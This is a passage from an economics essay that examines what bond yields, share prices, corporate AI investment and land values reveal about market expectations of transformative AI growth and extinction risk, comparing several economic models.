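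The estimate also depends on which releases are included. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It estimated that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by 0.132 points per release, about a third more than the later estimate. The dates are also partly a matter of judgment, since the earlier version dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to March 2024 and the later one to May.

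Christensen and Rudebusch object to the long windows because plenty of unrelated news can arrive in twelve weeks. Their own results from three-day windows partly answer this objection, since the ten-year real yield fell by nearly one percentage point in total, or about 0.04 points per release. But they used nearly the same releases, so their results are not independent confirmation.

The timing of the decline is harder to explain. Yields began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release, earlier than most investors would have known about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that people betting on GPT-5's release date began to expect it only four days in advance, although information about the model had been coming out for months. Some of the early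 decline could therefore be unrelated to AI.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed: their makers keep them secret and sell access. Other laboratories, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren added these and compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, using the 15 trading days before and after each release.

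The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions, by a little over half as much. When Björkegren combined all the releases, the effect was close to zero, so the many declines are consistent with the overall rise in yields.

The different response of yields to open and closed models is another puzzle, because the two use similar technology. If yields respond to what AI can do, both kinds of release should move them in the same direction. Open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest, since each can build its own version. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to be more dangerous.

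The contrast between open and closed releases may also be partly luck. Björkegren divided the releases in five ways, including by the model's quality and by whether a Chinese laboratory had made it, and only the open-closed division showed a statistically significant difference. If the five tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 1% level by chance about 5% of the time. In some checks, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from their general upward trend. The decline around closed releases was more reliable.

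The two studies differ on whether the response of yields to a model release depends on how the release changes AI forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the expected date of general AI closer and those that pushed it back. That sample mixes open and closed models, whose effects would offset each other. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when the date moved closer, but the estimate is very imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell around good-news releases after adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, though the result was less statistically significant.

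### What short-sighted households could explain

Household myopia could help explain why long-term real yields are near 3% instead of 6% or more. Even if bond traders expect a boom, they will raise long-term yields only as far as they expect households and firms to raise short-term rates later. But yields would be just as low if traders expected no boom. If the movements around release dates are real, inattention among bond traders probably isn't why yields are low.

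Myopia is a poor explanation for the declines in yields. News that would raise yields by 0.1 percentage points if everyone looked ahead might raise them by 0.04 points, or not at all, if households are short-sighted. For yields to fall, traders would also have to expect households to mistake their early gains for a windfall and save them. In the earlier example of a six-year boom, the ten-year yield fell when households never revised their idea of a normal income, but not when they learned from experience. Traders would therefore have to foresee both the boom and that households would misunderstand it for a long time.

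Short-sighted households also make it harder to interpret the declines as relief about extinction. Trading alone cannot price extinction, so yields would fall only to the extent that people who became less worried saved more. If the investors who follow AI account for 10% of consumption, the yearly probability they assign to extinction would have to fall by nearly one percentage point per release to lower yields by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, it would have to fall by 29 points, but investors could not have started with a probability that high while long-term real yields were below 2%.

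Households that pay no attention to a new AI model do not buy more bonds because of it. If AI releases lower yields, they must do so through people who notice them, such as wealthy investors who save more of their gains or bondholders who become more confident that the government will repay.

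## Other reasons yields can fall when growth prospects improve

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household, so faster growth makes everyone richer and everyone wants to save less. An actual boom could enrich some people while others lose their jobs. It could also change how safe government bonds are and how much firms want to borrow. Economists have built economic models of these effects, partly to explain why bond yields fell around the release dates of new AI models. Some of these explanations assume that households look ahead, so they compete with household myopia rather than adding to it.

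### Gains that go to shareholders

Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI can automate most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the Ramsey rule would put the interest rate at 12%. In the model, the safe rate instead falls to near zero, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution.

In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth toward people who invest in risky assets such as shares. Other people live mainly on their wages and keep their savings in safe bonds. If AI makes their work less valuable and they own no part of the companies that gain, they will have less to spend in the future even though the economy has more. They want to save for that future, so they accept a low yield on safe bonds.

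Suppose that shareholders account for 30% of consumption and workers for 70%. If total consumption grows by 11% and workers' consumption falls by 1%, shareholders' consumption grows by 39%. A worker with logarithmic utility and a ρ of 1% would lend at about 0%, while a shareholder certain of the gain would borrow at 40%.

Shareholders would therefore borrow until the rate rose, unless they could not borrow more or feared that the gains would not arrive. In Maresca's 2026 model, the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Anyone who could borrow at close to zero and buy shares would make a large profit on average. The safe rate can stay low only if risk or borrowing limits stop people from doing this, so the result depends on these obstacles as much as on AI.

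PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests that households that might lose their jobs to AI save more as a precaution. This related effect does not require a class of losers. Suppose that total consumption will grow by 5% next year, but one household in ten will see its consumption halve while the rest gain 11%. Nobody knows who will be unlucky or can buy insurance. With logarithmic utility and no impatience, an extra unit of consumption is worth 0.9 ÷ 1.11 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.01 times as much next year as today. The interest rate is then about −1%, compared with +5% if everyone's consumption grew by 5%.

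In an MIT Sloan article, Farboodi also mentioned labor market disruption as a possible reason for the fall in yields. This is plausible for moderate growth because, in the example, a fairly small risk of a large loss outweighs a 5% average gain. But if the lucky households gained 39% instead of 11%, total consumption would grow by 30% and the rate would be about 18%. To offset the effect of explosive growth on the rate, the risk would have to be much more widespread or the losses much deeper.

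### Wealthy owners who save most of their income

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, presents a model in which interest rates eventually fall although nobody becomes poorer. Workers spend their whole wage. Capitalists own all the capital, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they spend a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

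r = ρ/(1 + θW)

Here W is the capitalists' wealth and θ measures how much they want wealth for its own sake. If θ is zero, the rate is ρ. Otherwise, more wealth means more saving and a lower rate.

AI increases W because it performs tasks that workers used to do, and its owners collect the income. In Caballero's numerical example, where ρ is 7%, the capital stock grows by a third, workers' share of income falls from 67% to 62%, and the interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. Wages still rise because workers have more ordinary capital, such as tools and buildings, to work with. Caballero chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.

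The interest rate rises before it falls. The economy has two stable states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot, and it would never leave the first if investors priced everything correctly. It moves to the second only if they overestimate the return on capital for a while. Their optimism raises share prices, so firms build more, and capitalists cut their own consumption to pay for it. During the boom, the interest rate equals the return that capital actually earns plus the extra return that investors mistakenly expect.

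In the example, investors begin by expecting five percentage points too much. If they learn slowly, they still expect 3.3 points too much after ten years, but by then the economy has enough capital to reach the second state without their optimism. If they learn quickly, their error shrinks to about half a point over the same period. Share prices crash before the economy has enough capital, and it gradually returns to its original state and interest rate.

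Caballero cites the declines in long-term yields as consistent with the model, because progress in AI would point to a richer final state with lower rates. But Caballero also suggests that the current AI boom could be the transition to that state, during which good news should raise rates over the next few years and lower them only later. Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around releases with good news about AI progress, which fits the model's final state better than its transition.

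The model also describes a one-time increase in wealth, since nothing grows in either of its stable states. While the capitalists' consumption grows, its growth rate adds to the interest rate one for one, as in the Ramsey rule. In the numerical example, the desire for wealth lowers the initial interest rate by about four percentage points. That could offset the effect of a few points of extra growth, but 30% growth would still raise the rate greatly, at least until capitalists had become many times richer.

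### Safer government debt

Both of those models explain why the safe interest rate might fall, but a Treasury yield could also fall because investors come to see Treasuries as safer. Hanno Lustig (Economic Strategy Group, 2026) argues that since the pandemic investors have lost confidence that the US government will raise taxes after a spending shock, so bondholders now bear the risk. Kung, Lustig and Paron say in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would reduce that risk.

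A government repays its bondholders from its tax revenue minus its non-interest spending. Growth raises tax revenue at least in proportion to incomes, partly because people move into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments follow prices, not wages, once a person has retired. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Kung and colleagues report that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

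They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4% of its market value of $32.1 trillion. If investors priced in the whole gain, nominal yields would fall by 0.7 percentage points according to one passage and 1.01 according to another. A 4% gain matches the larger figure if the debt has an average duration of four years, and the smaller one if the duration is nearly six. With an extra half point of growth, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

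This calculation already includes the Ramsey rule effect, because Kung and colleagues let real interest rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run. Without that rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. Growth still pushes interest rates up, but the improvement in the government's finances outweighs this effect.

Explosive growth would raise yields on balance. Safer debt can lower a yield only by as much as investors demand for the risk, which cannot be very much when the whole ten-year yield is about 5%. The explanation therefore applies to modest growth, which is the case that Kung and colleagues emphasize. The CBO expects a modest effect from AI, an additional 0.1 points of growth a year, according to the German development bank KfW (2026).

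The estimates imply that a one-point slowdown in growth would reduce the value of the debt by 87%, which is hard to believe unless Congress did nothing in response. Congress might also use the extra revenue from faster growth for tax cuts or new spending. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. A report from the Yale Budget Lab, covered by Fortune (2026), found that AI would fully reverse the growth of the debt only if the government did not support the workers displaced by AI.

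Good evidence suggests that bond investors pay attention to deficits. Using days when the CBO published the expected cost of a bill, Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025) estimate in *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 0.0675 percentage points. But this response is far too weak for the AI account, which needs a fall of 0.7 points or more. By the CBO's rule of thumb, growth that is 0.1 points slower adds $388 billion to deficits over a decade, so growth that is 0.1 points faster should improve the budget by about $39 billion a year, or little more than 0.1% of GDP. If investors responded as they do to new bills, the ten-year yield would fall by less than 0.01 points. The improvement would keep growing after the first decade, but it would have to exceed 10% of GDP to lower the yield by 0.7 points.

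Investors may respond weakly to a bill because they had expected it or doubt that it will pass, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates. Kung and colleagues find that the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around the average AI release. To explain that decline, investors would have to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points per release if Kung and colleagues' valuation is right, but if the evidence from bills is right, they would have to conclude from each release that deficits will be smaller by 1% of GDP forever.

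Credit default swaps offer another test. If AI news makes a US default less likely, insurance against default should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. They also looked at corporate spreads, the extra yield on company bonds over Treasuries. If only the government's credit had improved, the spreads should have widened when AI news was good. Instead they narrowed slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance, and widened around releases with bad news. (AI may also change how risky the companies are, which makes the spreads harder to interpret.)

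Both ordinary and inflation-linked yields fell, whereas less fear of inflation would have lowered only ordinary yields. This weakens one possible defense of the fiscal account, which is that the United States is more likely to inflate its debts away than to default on them, and default insurance does not pay out for inflation. Investors may still have demanded a smaller premium for other risks of holding long-term bonds. PIMCO estimates that falling term premiums account for about half of the decline in long-term yields around AI releases, so the fiscal account could explain some of the decline.

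### Firms that want to invest

Investment pushes interest rates up because firms preparing for a boom compete for savings before incomes rise. Cowen based his prediction of higher real rates largely on this demand for savings.

AI companies are already spending at a rate of $750 billion to $850 billion a year, according to an investor quoted in Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. That is roughly 2.5% of US GDP. If all of it came out of American consumption, households would have to spend 2.5% less than usual, and the interest rate would have to rise until they were willing to do so. This assumption exaggerates the effect, because some of the money comes from abroad and some replaces investment that companies would have made anyway.

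Borrowing on this scale can raise long-term yields even if it does not change the expected path of short-term rates. When a company sells thirty-year bonds, the investors who buy them take on the risk of holding them and have less room for thirty-year Treasuries. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect the financing needs of data centers to be large and persistent. Yields could then rise only because there are more long-term bonds to hold, so it would be a mistake to read the rise as a forecast of growth.

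Good news about productivity can lead firms to delay investment. A company that expects much better chips in two years may postpone a data center because it cannot get its money back after building one. Andrews and Farboodi mention such delays as a way for this news to lower interest rates. Companies might delay some projects, but current spending suggests that AI companies as a group are not waiting.

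### A race to get rich before AI arrives

The largest predicted increase in interest rates comes from an earlier model by the economist who argued that AGI could lower them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives, and that productivity then grows by 30% a year. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on how much capital it owns on that day. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labor.

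Before AI arrives, capital therefore earns an ordinary return and also entitles its owner to a share of everyone's future wages. A bond earns only interest, so people will hold bonds only if the interest rate is high enough to make up for the missing share. The table shows real interest rates in the first year after households start to expect AI, using two forecasts of when it will arrive.

| Forecast of AI's arrival | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with the race | Thirty-year rate without the race | Thirty-year rate with the race |
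|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Ajeya Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Based on Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without the race, expected growth raises the thirty-year rate but barely affects the one-year rate. The race raises both, and it raises the one-year rate more under the Metaculus forecast because AI is more likely to arrive soon under that forecast.

Households save about 80% of output at first, whereas in the version without the race they run down their capital because they expect to be rich. Since they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, the extra saving gives nobody a larger share. It also lowers the return on capital, even while the interest rate stays high. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real-world obstacles to moderate them.

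The prediction of high interest rates depends on bonds not counting toward a household's share of AI labor. If that share instead depended on total wealth, whatever the assets, a Treasury bond would count as much as factory stock of the same value. People would then accept the same return on both, and as they saved more to compete for AI labor, they would push safe yields down.

In Maresca's earlier model, every household can buy capital before AI arrives, but in the later one, the people whose saving determines the safe rate do not share in the gains from AI.

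### How to tell the explanations apart

The table compares these mechanisms with household myopia. The predictions for corporate spreads are the least certain because most of the models do not include corporate bonds that can default.

| Explanation | Who must look ahead | Safe yields on good AI news | Corporate spreads | Saving and inequality | Observation that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
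| Household myopia | Bond traders, if anyone | Rise less than the Ramsey rule predicts, or not at all | No clear prediction | Households do not change their saving in advance; no prediction for inequality | Households save less once someone explains the coming boom to them |
| Gains go to shareholders | Workers who will lose income | Fall | Probably widen, as investors demand more for risk | Workers save more; inequality rises | People in exposed jobs save more after AI news |
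| Wealthy owners save more | Investors in AI companies | Rise for the near future, fall for the distant future | No prediction | The wealthy save more; inequality rises, though wages do too | Near-term forward rates rise while distant ones fall |
| Safer government debt | Bond investors | Fall, but only for governments that gain revenue | Widen, because Treasuries improve more than company bonds | No change needed in either | Default insurance gets cheaper, or US yields fall relative to those of other safe borrowers |
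| Firms want to invest | Firms and their lenders | Rise | Widen if firms borrow heavily | Households save more because rates are higher; no clear prediction for inequality | Yields rise when companies announce larger investment plans |
| Race for wealth | Households | Rise sharply, if bonds do not count toward the prize | No prediction | Saving soars; inequality rises if some households cannot join in | Saving and interest rates rise together while the return on capital falls |

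Data on individual households would help settle the question more than further data on yields, because several explanations imply the same movement in yields but opposite changes in saving. Economists could give a random group of people credible information about AI, as Coibion and colleagues did with monetary policy, and then follow their bank accounts. If those who learned of the boom spent more, the earlier low yields would look like the result of inattention. If people in threatened jobs saved more, greater attention would not raise yields much, since better-informed households might save even more.

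### Which explanations work with short-sighted households

Myopia could explain some of the missing rise in yields, and saving by worried workers could explain the rest. The two effects must come from different households, because a household that ignores AI cannot also save because of it. An estimate that adds them together therefore has to count each household only once.

Short-sighted workers can even reverse the effect on yields. Suppose workers' saving determines the interest rate, and AI reduces their income by 3% a year for six years. This is the earlier six-year boom with the signs reversed, so the same formula applies. If all workers looked ahead, the ten-year yield would initially fall by 1.8 percentage points. If 80% of them looked at least a year ahead and the other 20% learned from experience, it would fall by 0.7 points. If the other 20% never accepted their losses as permanent,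 the yield would rise by 0.9 points, because they would keep trying to borrow while they waited for their old incomes to return.

The race for wealth requires even more foresight, since a household has to prepare for an event that may be decades away. Maresca acknowledges that the average household probably expects present conditions to persist, and suggests a version in which only some people expect AI. Those people might compete harder than households do in the original model. If everyone else saves as usual, each extra unit of capital secures a larger share of the prize, so the few who expect AI have a strong reason to borrow from the rest. How much this would raise interest rates depends on how much they could borrow.

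Caballero's mechanism does not need workers to look ahead, because they own nothing and spend what they earn. Wealthy people can save a large part of the income AI later brings them even if they did not expect AI. Bond traders who foresee where that income will go can lower distant yields now, but only if they look past the investment boom and are confident that it will leave enough capital behind.

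The fiscal explanation is stronger if households are myopic. Kung and colleagues assume that real rates rise with growth, which offsets almost half of bondholders' gain. If households do not notice the boom, real rates rise less and bondholders keep more of the gain. If rates do not rise at all, an extra 0.1 points of growth is worth the full $2.5 trillion to them. But investors must still look very far ahead. Kung and colleagues estimate that the government's budgets over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion to bondholders, so the entire value of the debt depends on surpluses after 2055.

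Investment by firms also has a larger effect on interest rates when households are short-sighted. Suppose it takes 2.5% of output away from consumers every year. Households that look ahead know that next year will be just as lean, so they have no reason to borrow. The 20% that do not look ahead expect to spend normally next year, so they want to borrow now. With φ = 0.8 and σ = 1, this raises the one-year rate by half a percentage point, before counting any growth that the investment brings.

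## What stocks and other assets can reveal

A bond's payments are fixed, so news of a boom can change its price only through interest rates, which depend partly on how much households save. Dividends grow with profits, so an investor who foresees a boom can gain from owning shares even if no household sees it coming. Share prices might therefore reflect forecasts that bond yields do not, but they are harder to interpret because growth affects them in opposite ways.

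### Why faster growth can raise or lower share prices

Suppose a company will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g forever, and shareholders require a return of r a year. (Here r includes a premium for risk, so it is higher than the real interest rate.) Today's value of all the dividends is D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + …, which adds up to D/(r − g). Dividing by D gives

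price/dividend = 1/(r − g)

Faster growth raises future dividends, but if it also raises interest rates, investors discount those dividends more heavily. An extinction hazard that everyone recognizes raises r but not g. The following example, which is not from any of the works discussed here, starts from a required return of 6% and growth of 2% and keeps the risk premium constant.

| What changes | r | g | Price/dividend |
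|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 2% | 25 |
| Growth rises by two points, everyone looks ahead, σ = 1 | 8% | 4% | 25 |
| Growth rises by two points, everyone looks ahead, σ = 2 | 7% | 4% | 33 |
| Growth rises by two points, everyone looks ahead, σ = 0.5 | 10% | 4% | 17 |
| Growth rises by two points, household myopia holds r fixed | 6% | 4% | 50 |
| Everyone comes to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 7% | 2% | 20 |

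If everyone looks ahead and σ is below 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does, and share prices fall. Chow and colleagues state the condition on σ the wrong way round in their 2023 paper, but they are right in their example that good news about growth would make share prices fall sharply at σ = 0.1.

Economists do not know σ well enough to say whether the ratio in the example would rise or fall. The estimates by Chow's group imply a σ of about 1.9, which would raise the ratio to about 33. Gormsen and Lazarus use similar growth forecasts but get a σ of about 0.5, which would lower the ratio to 17.

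Dividends may also grow at a different rate from the economy. If a two-point rise in economic growth raised dividend growth by four points, share prices would hold steady even at σ = 0.5. But shareholders often miss out on growth. The investing website Evidence Investor describes research that found no reliable link across countries between how fast an economy grows and what its shareholders earn. (Investors may have paid for the growth in advance, which would leave them with ordinary returns.)

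Chow and colleagues say AI profits might not reach people who own listed shares, because a private company might develop the technology, a government might seize it, or the developer might have promised to give away profits above some limit.

Comparing shares with each other reduces the problem with interest rates. A reply to the forum post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* suggests watching chipmakers relative to the whole market. A higher interest rate lowers both prices, so the ratio mostly reflects which companies investors expect to profit. The effect does not cancel completely, because interest rates matter more for companies whose profits lie further in the future. The comparison also reveals almost nothing about the risk of extinction, which would make all shares worthless.

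### If only the market looks ahead

In the example with household myopia, households do not foresee the growth, so they save as usual and r stays at 6%. A stock trader who foresees it will collect the higher dividends whatever households do, and will pay up to 50 times the dividend for a share. A bond trader with the same forecast gains from it only if interest rates eventually rise. Under household myopia, traders' foresight may therefore affect share prices more than bond yields.

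A doubling of the price is an extreme result, partly because the formula assumes that the faster growth lasts forever. If growth returned to 2% after ten years, the ratio would be only about 29. Households would also probably learn from the boom once it arrived, and traders who expected this would discount later dividends at a higher rate. The effect also depends on how much money these traders control. If those who foresee the boom hold a tenth of the money in the market, the ratio rises only from 25 to about 26, based on a wealth-weighted average like the one used earlier for bond yields.

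Share prices depend heavily on distant years even in normal times. Goldman Sachs estimates that profits more than ten years away make up about 75% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which is close to a 25-year high (Siddarth S, 2026, *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets*). In the formula, dividends more than ten years away account for 68% of the price when the ratio is 25, and 83% when it is 50.

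A bubble could also push the ratio from 25 to 50 without affecting bond yields, if people buy shares only because they hope to resell them at a higher price. The dividends that would show whether the higher price was justified are mostly decades away.

Statistical tests do not solve this problem. The most widely used test looks for prices that grow at an accelerating rate, on the theory that only speculation produces this pattern. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth and nobody speculated. The test falsely detected a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to price/dividend ratios.

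They then tried to remove the part of actual share prices that productivity, investment in information technology and patents could explain. The test still found a bubble in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI rally of 2020–2025. The latter result is only weak evidence that the AI rally is sound. High share prices can lead companies to invest more and file more patents, so the adjustment may also remove part of a bubble.

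Bubbles can also occur when investors look ahead. In the model of *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025), a bubble is the only possible outcome even though investors are rational and know that prices will eventually collapse. In Caballero's model, investors' excessive optimism finances capital that later justifies some of that optimism.

### Why did interest rates change?

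Among the G7 countries, Gormsen and Lazarus find no relationship between how far real interest rates fell from 1990 to 2023 and how share valuations changed. They argue that the effect of lower rates on share prices depends on why rates fell. Lower expected growth reduces both the discount rate and future dividends. Greater uncertainty reduces the safe rate but leads shareholders to demand a larger premium. Only what they call pure discounting, which works like a change in patience, affects shares and bonds equally.

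This is the remainder, the part of a rate change that growth and uncertainty do not explain. It makes up 0.9 points of the 2.5-point fall in the US real rate. That should have raised share prices, and American shares did become more expensive relative to earnings. In Japan, the real rate fell by 3.3 points, but the collapse in growth forecasts should have lowered it further. The remainder was therefore positive, and Japanese valuations fell. Across the G7, the remainder explains about 80% of the differences in how valuations changed, which is a close fit but based on only seven countries.

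The effect of growth forecasts on share prices is much harder to detect. In the US data, a one-point rise in expected growth is associated with a three-year return 1.5 points lower, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

Household myopia would be easy to mistake for pure discounting. Suppose growth forecasts rise by one percentage point. At σ = 0.5, the real rate should rise by two points, but households keep saving as before and the rate does not move. The method would then yield a two-point fall in pure discounting. Share prices would rise, just as they would if investors had become more patient.

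### What companies' spending on AI implies

One can also infer what companies expect from how much they invest, rather than from asset prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Those companies invested $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest about $2.45 trillion in total from 2024 to 2027. Productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for that spending to break even.

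One such jump would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that two more jumps of the same size could follow, each with a 50% probability. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the larger numbers in the table come from this assumption, not from the investment data. The last two columns show the effect on interest rates in a model where everyone looks ahead, σ is 1 and people are fairly averse to risk.

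| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Change in safe rate (points) | Change in equity premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| One further jump | 50% | 20% | 19% | +0.37 | +0.16 |
| Two further jumps | 25% | 58% | 39% | +0.55 | +0.61 |
| AI eventually becomes the whole economy | – | – | 100% | +0.53 | +3.14 |

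The main result, a safe rate about half a point higher and an equity premium about three points higher, applies only to the last row. The safe rate rises only slightly there, even though the model includes a 4% chance every year that consumption nearly doubles. People who dislike risk save in case the next jump does not come, and this saving offsets most of the effect of higher expected growth. Bond yields could therefore stay low even if all households looked ahead, provided investors expected growth to arrive in rare, unpredictable jumps.

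Wachter and Wachter derived the 4% chance from share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 paid annual dividends equal to 1.06% of its price. They assume that shareholders require a real return of about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year. But the 8% includes a premium of five percentage points over inflation-linked bonds. If investors demanded only three points, the same prices would imply growth of about 4.6%. Part of the growth could also come from share buybacks, which spread the same profits over fewer shares.

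The spending reflects what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Several AI companies may also be building for the same customers, with each expecting to win. To test this possibility, Wachter and Wachter assumed that every company plans as if it will be the only survivor. Even then, productivity would have to double for Amazon's spending to pay off, and rise sixfold for Oracle's. But if some of the companies fail, the economy will gain less than the table suggests.

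Investment is useful for forecasting growth because only managers and the people who finance them have to look ahead. It is less useful for forecasting extinction, because a company that ignores the danger will invest as much as one that thinks there is none.

### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares need not mean that investors are optimistic. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) mentions a joke among its sources that people should invest as a hedge against their own livelihoods. Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, turns this idea into a model. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen says that they made minor mathematical errors.)

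In Chen's model, each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50%. Most of the gains go to founders and others who own private stakes in AI companies. Ordinary investors end up with half their former share of the economy, so their consumption falls by 25%. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. They cannot buy the private stakes, but they can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple.

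| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If one in five singularities ended in extinction, the ratios in the last row would fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance has no value to investors who have died. Chen's formula gives ratios of about 9 in both cases if investors can insure themselves fully, for example by buying the private stakes. The premium should therefore shrink as more AI companies sell shares to the public.

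AI shares have earned much more than others, although they should earn less if people buy them for protection, because insurance is normally a bad investment on average. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their share prices followed weekly growth in the use of AI models. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed fifth outperformed the least exposed fifth by 0.6 percentage points a week, or more than 30 points a year.

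Just over two years of data cannot refute Chen's model, though. If investors had raised their estimate of the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1% in that time, the ratio for AI shares would have risen from 10.4 to 26.5. Anyone who already owned the shares would have made a large gain, and only later buyers would earn the low returns. Borri and colleagues themselves mention changing expectations as a possible explanation.

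Bonds offer another test of the insurance explanation, because they also pay out when displaced investors need the money. With Chen's numbers, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would lower the safe interest rate by about two percentage points. Yields have fallen around AI releases, as this predicts, but long-term real yields have risen overall since 2022. Insurance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AI shares are expensive.

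Like the explanations for low yields that rely on worried workers, this one requires people to look ahead.

### Land and commodities

AI might replace workers but not the land under a data center or the copper in its cables. Chow and colleagues point out that land and commodities could therefore become extremely valuable in a boom. Land has one advantage over shares as a source of forecasts, because a landowner can collect higher rents whichever AI company succeeds.

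But the value of land, like that of a share, depends on r − g, so higher interest rates can cancel the effect of rising rents. The forecast also requires that AI not find ways to use less land or copper, or to replace them with something cheaper. Extinction would make land and copper worthless. Pessimists cannot easily sell land short, so a high price may reflect only the views of the most optimistic buyers.

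### Reading several prices together

Long-term real yields and the price/dividend ratio of the whole share market are more informative together than separately. Widely recognized extinction risk raises yields and lowers share prices, whereas a boom that only traders foresee may raise share prices and leave yields almost unchanged. Comparing AI shares with other shares helps show whether AI caused the change. The yields should come from bonds with long maturities, since Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that the average dollar of value in US shares comes from payments about 20 years away.

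| Long-term real yields | Whole share market | AI shares relative to others | Possible reading | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises or holds steady | Rise | Markets and households expect faster growth | Heavy borrowing to build data centers |
| Hardly change | Rises | Rise | Markets expect faster growth and households do not react | A bubble, or growth that comes in rare jumps |
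| Fall | Rises | Rise | Investors fear that AI will displace them | Wealthy owners save more |
| Rise | Falls | Hardly change | People fear extinction | Tighter monetary policy |
| Fall | Falls | Hardly change | People fear a disaster they might survive | Weaker growth |

Prices in 2026 fit the first two rows best. Shares are very expensive relative to dividends, and long-term real yields are near 3%, higher than in 2022 but far below where they would be if everyone expected explosive growth. A widespread fear of extinction should have made shares cheaper. But if households ignore the hazard, shares reveal it no better than bonds do, because extinction would make both worthless at the same time.
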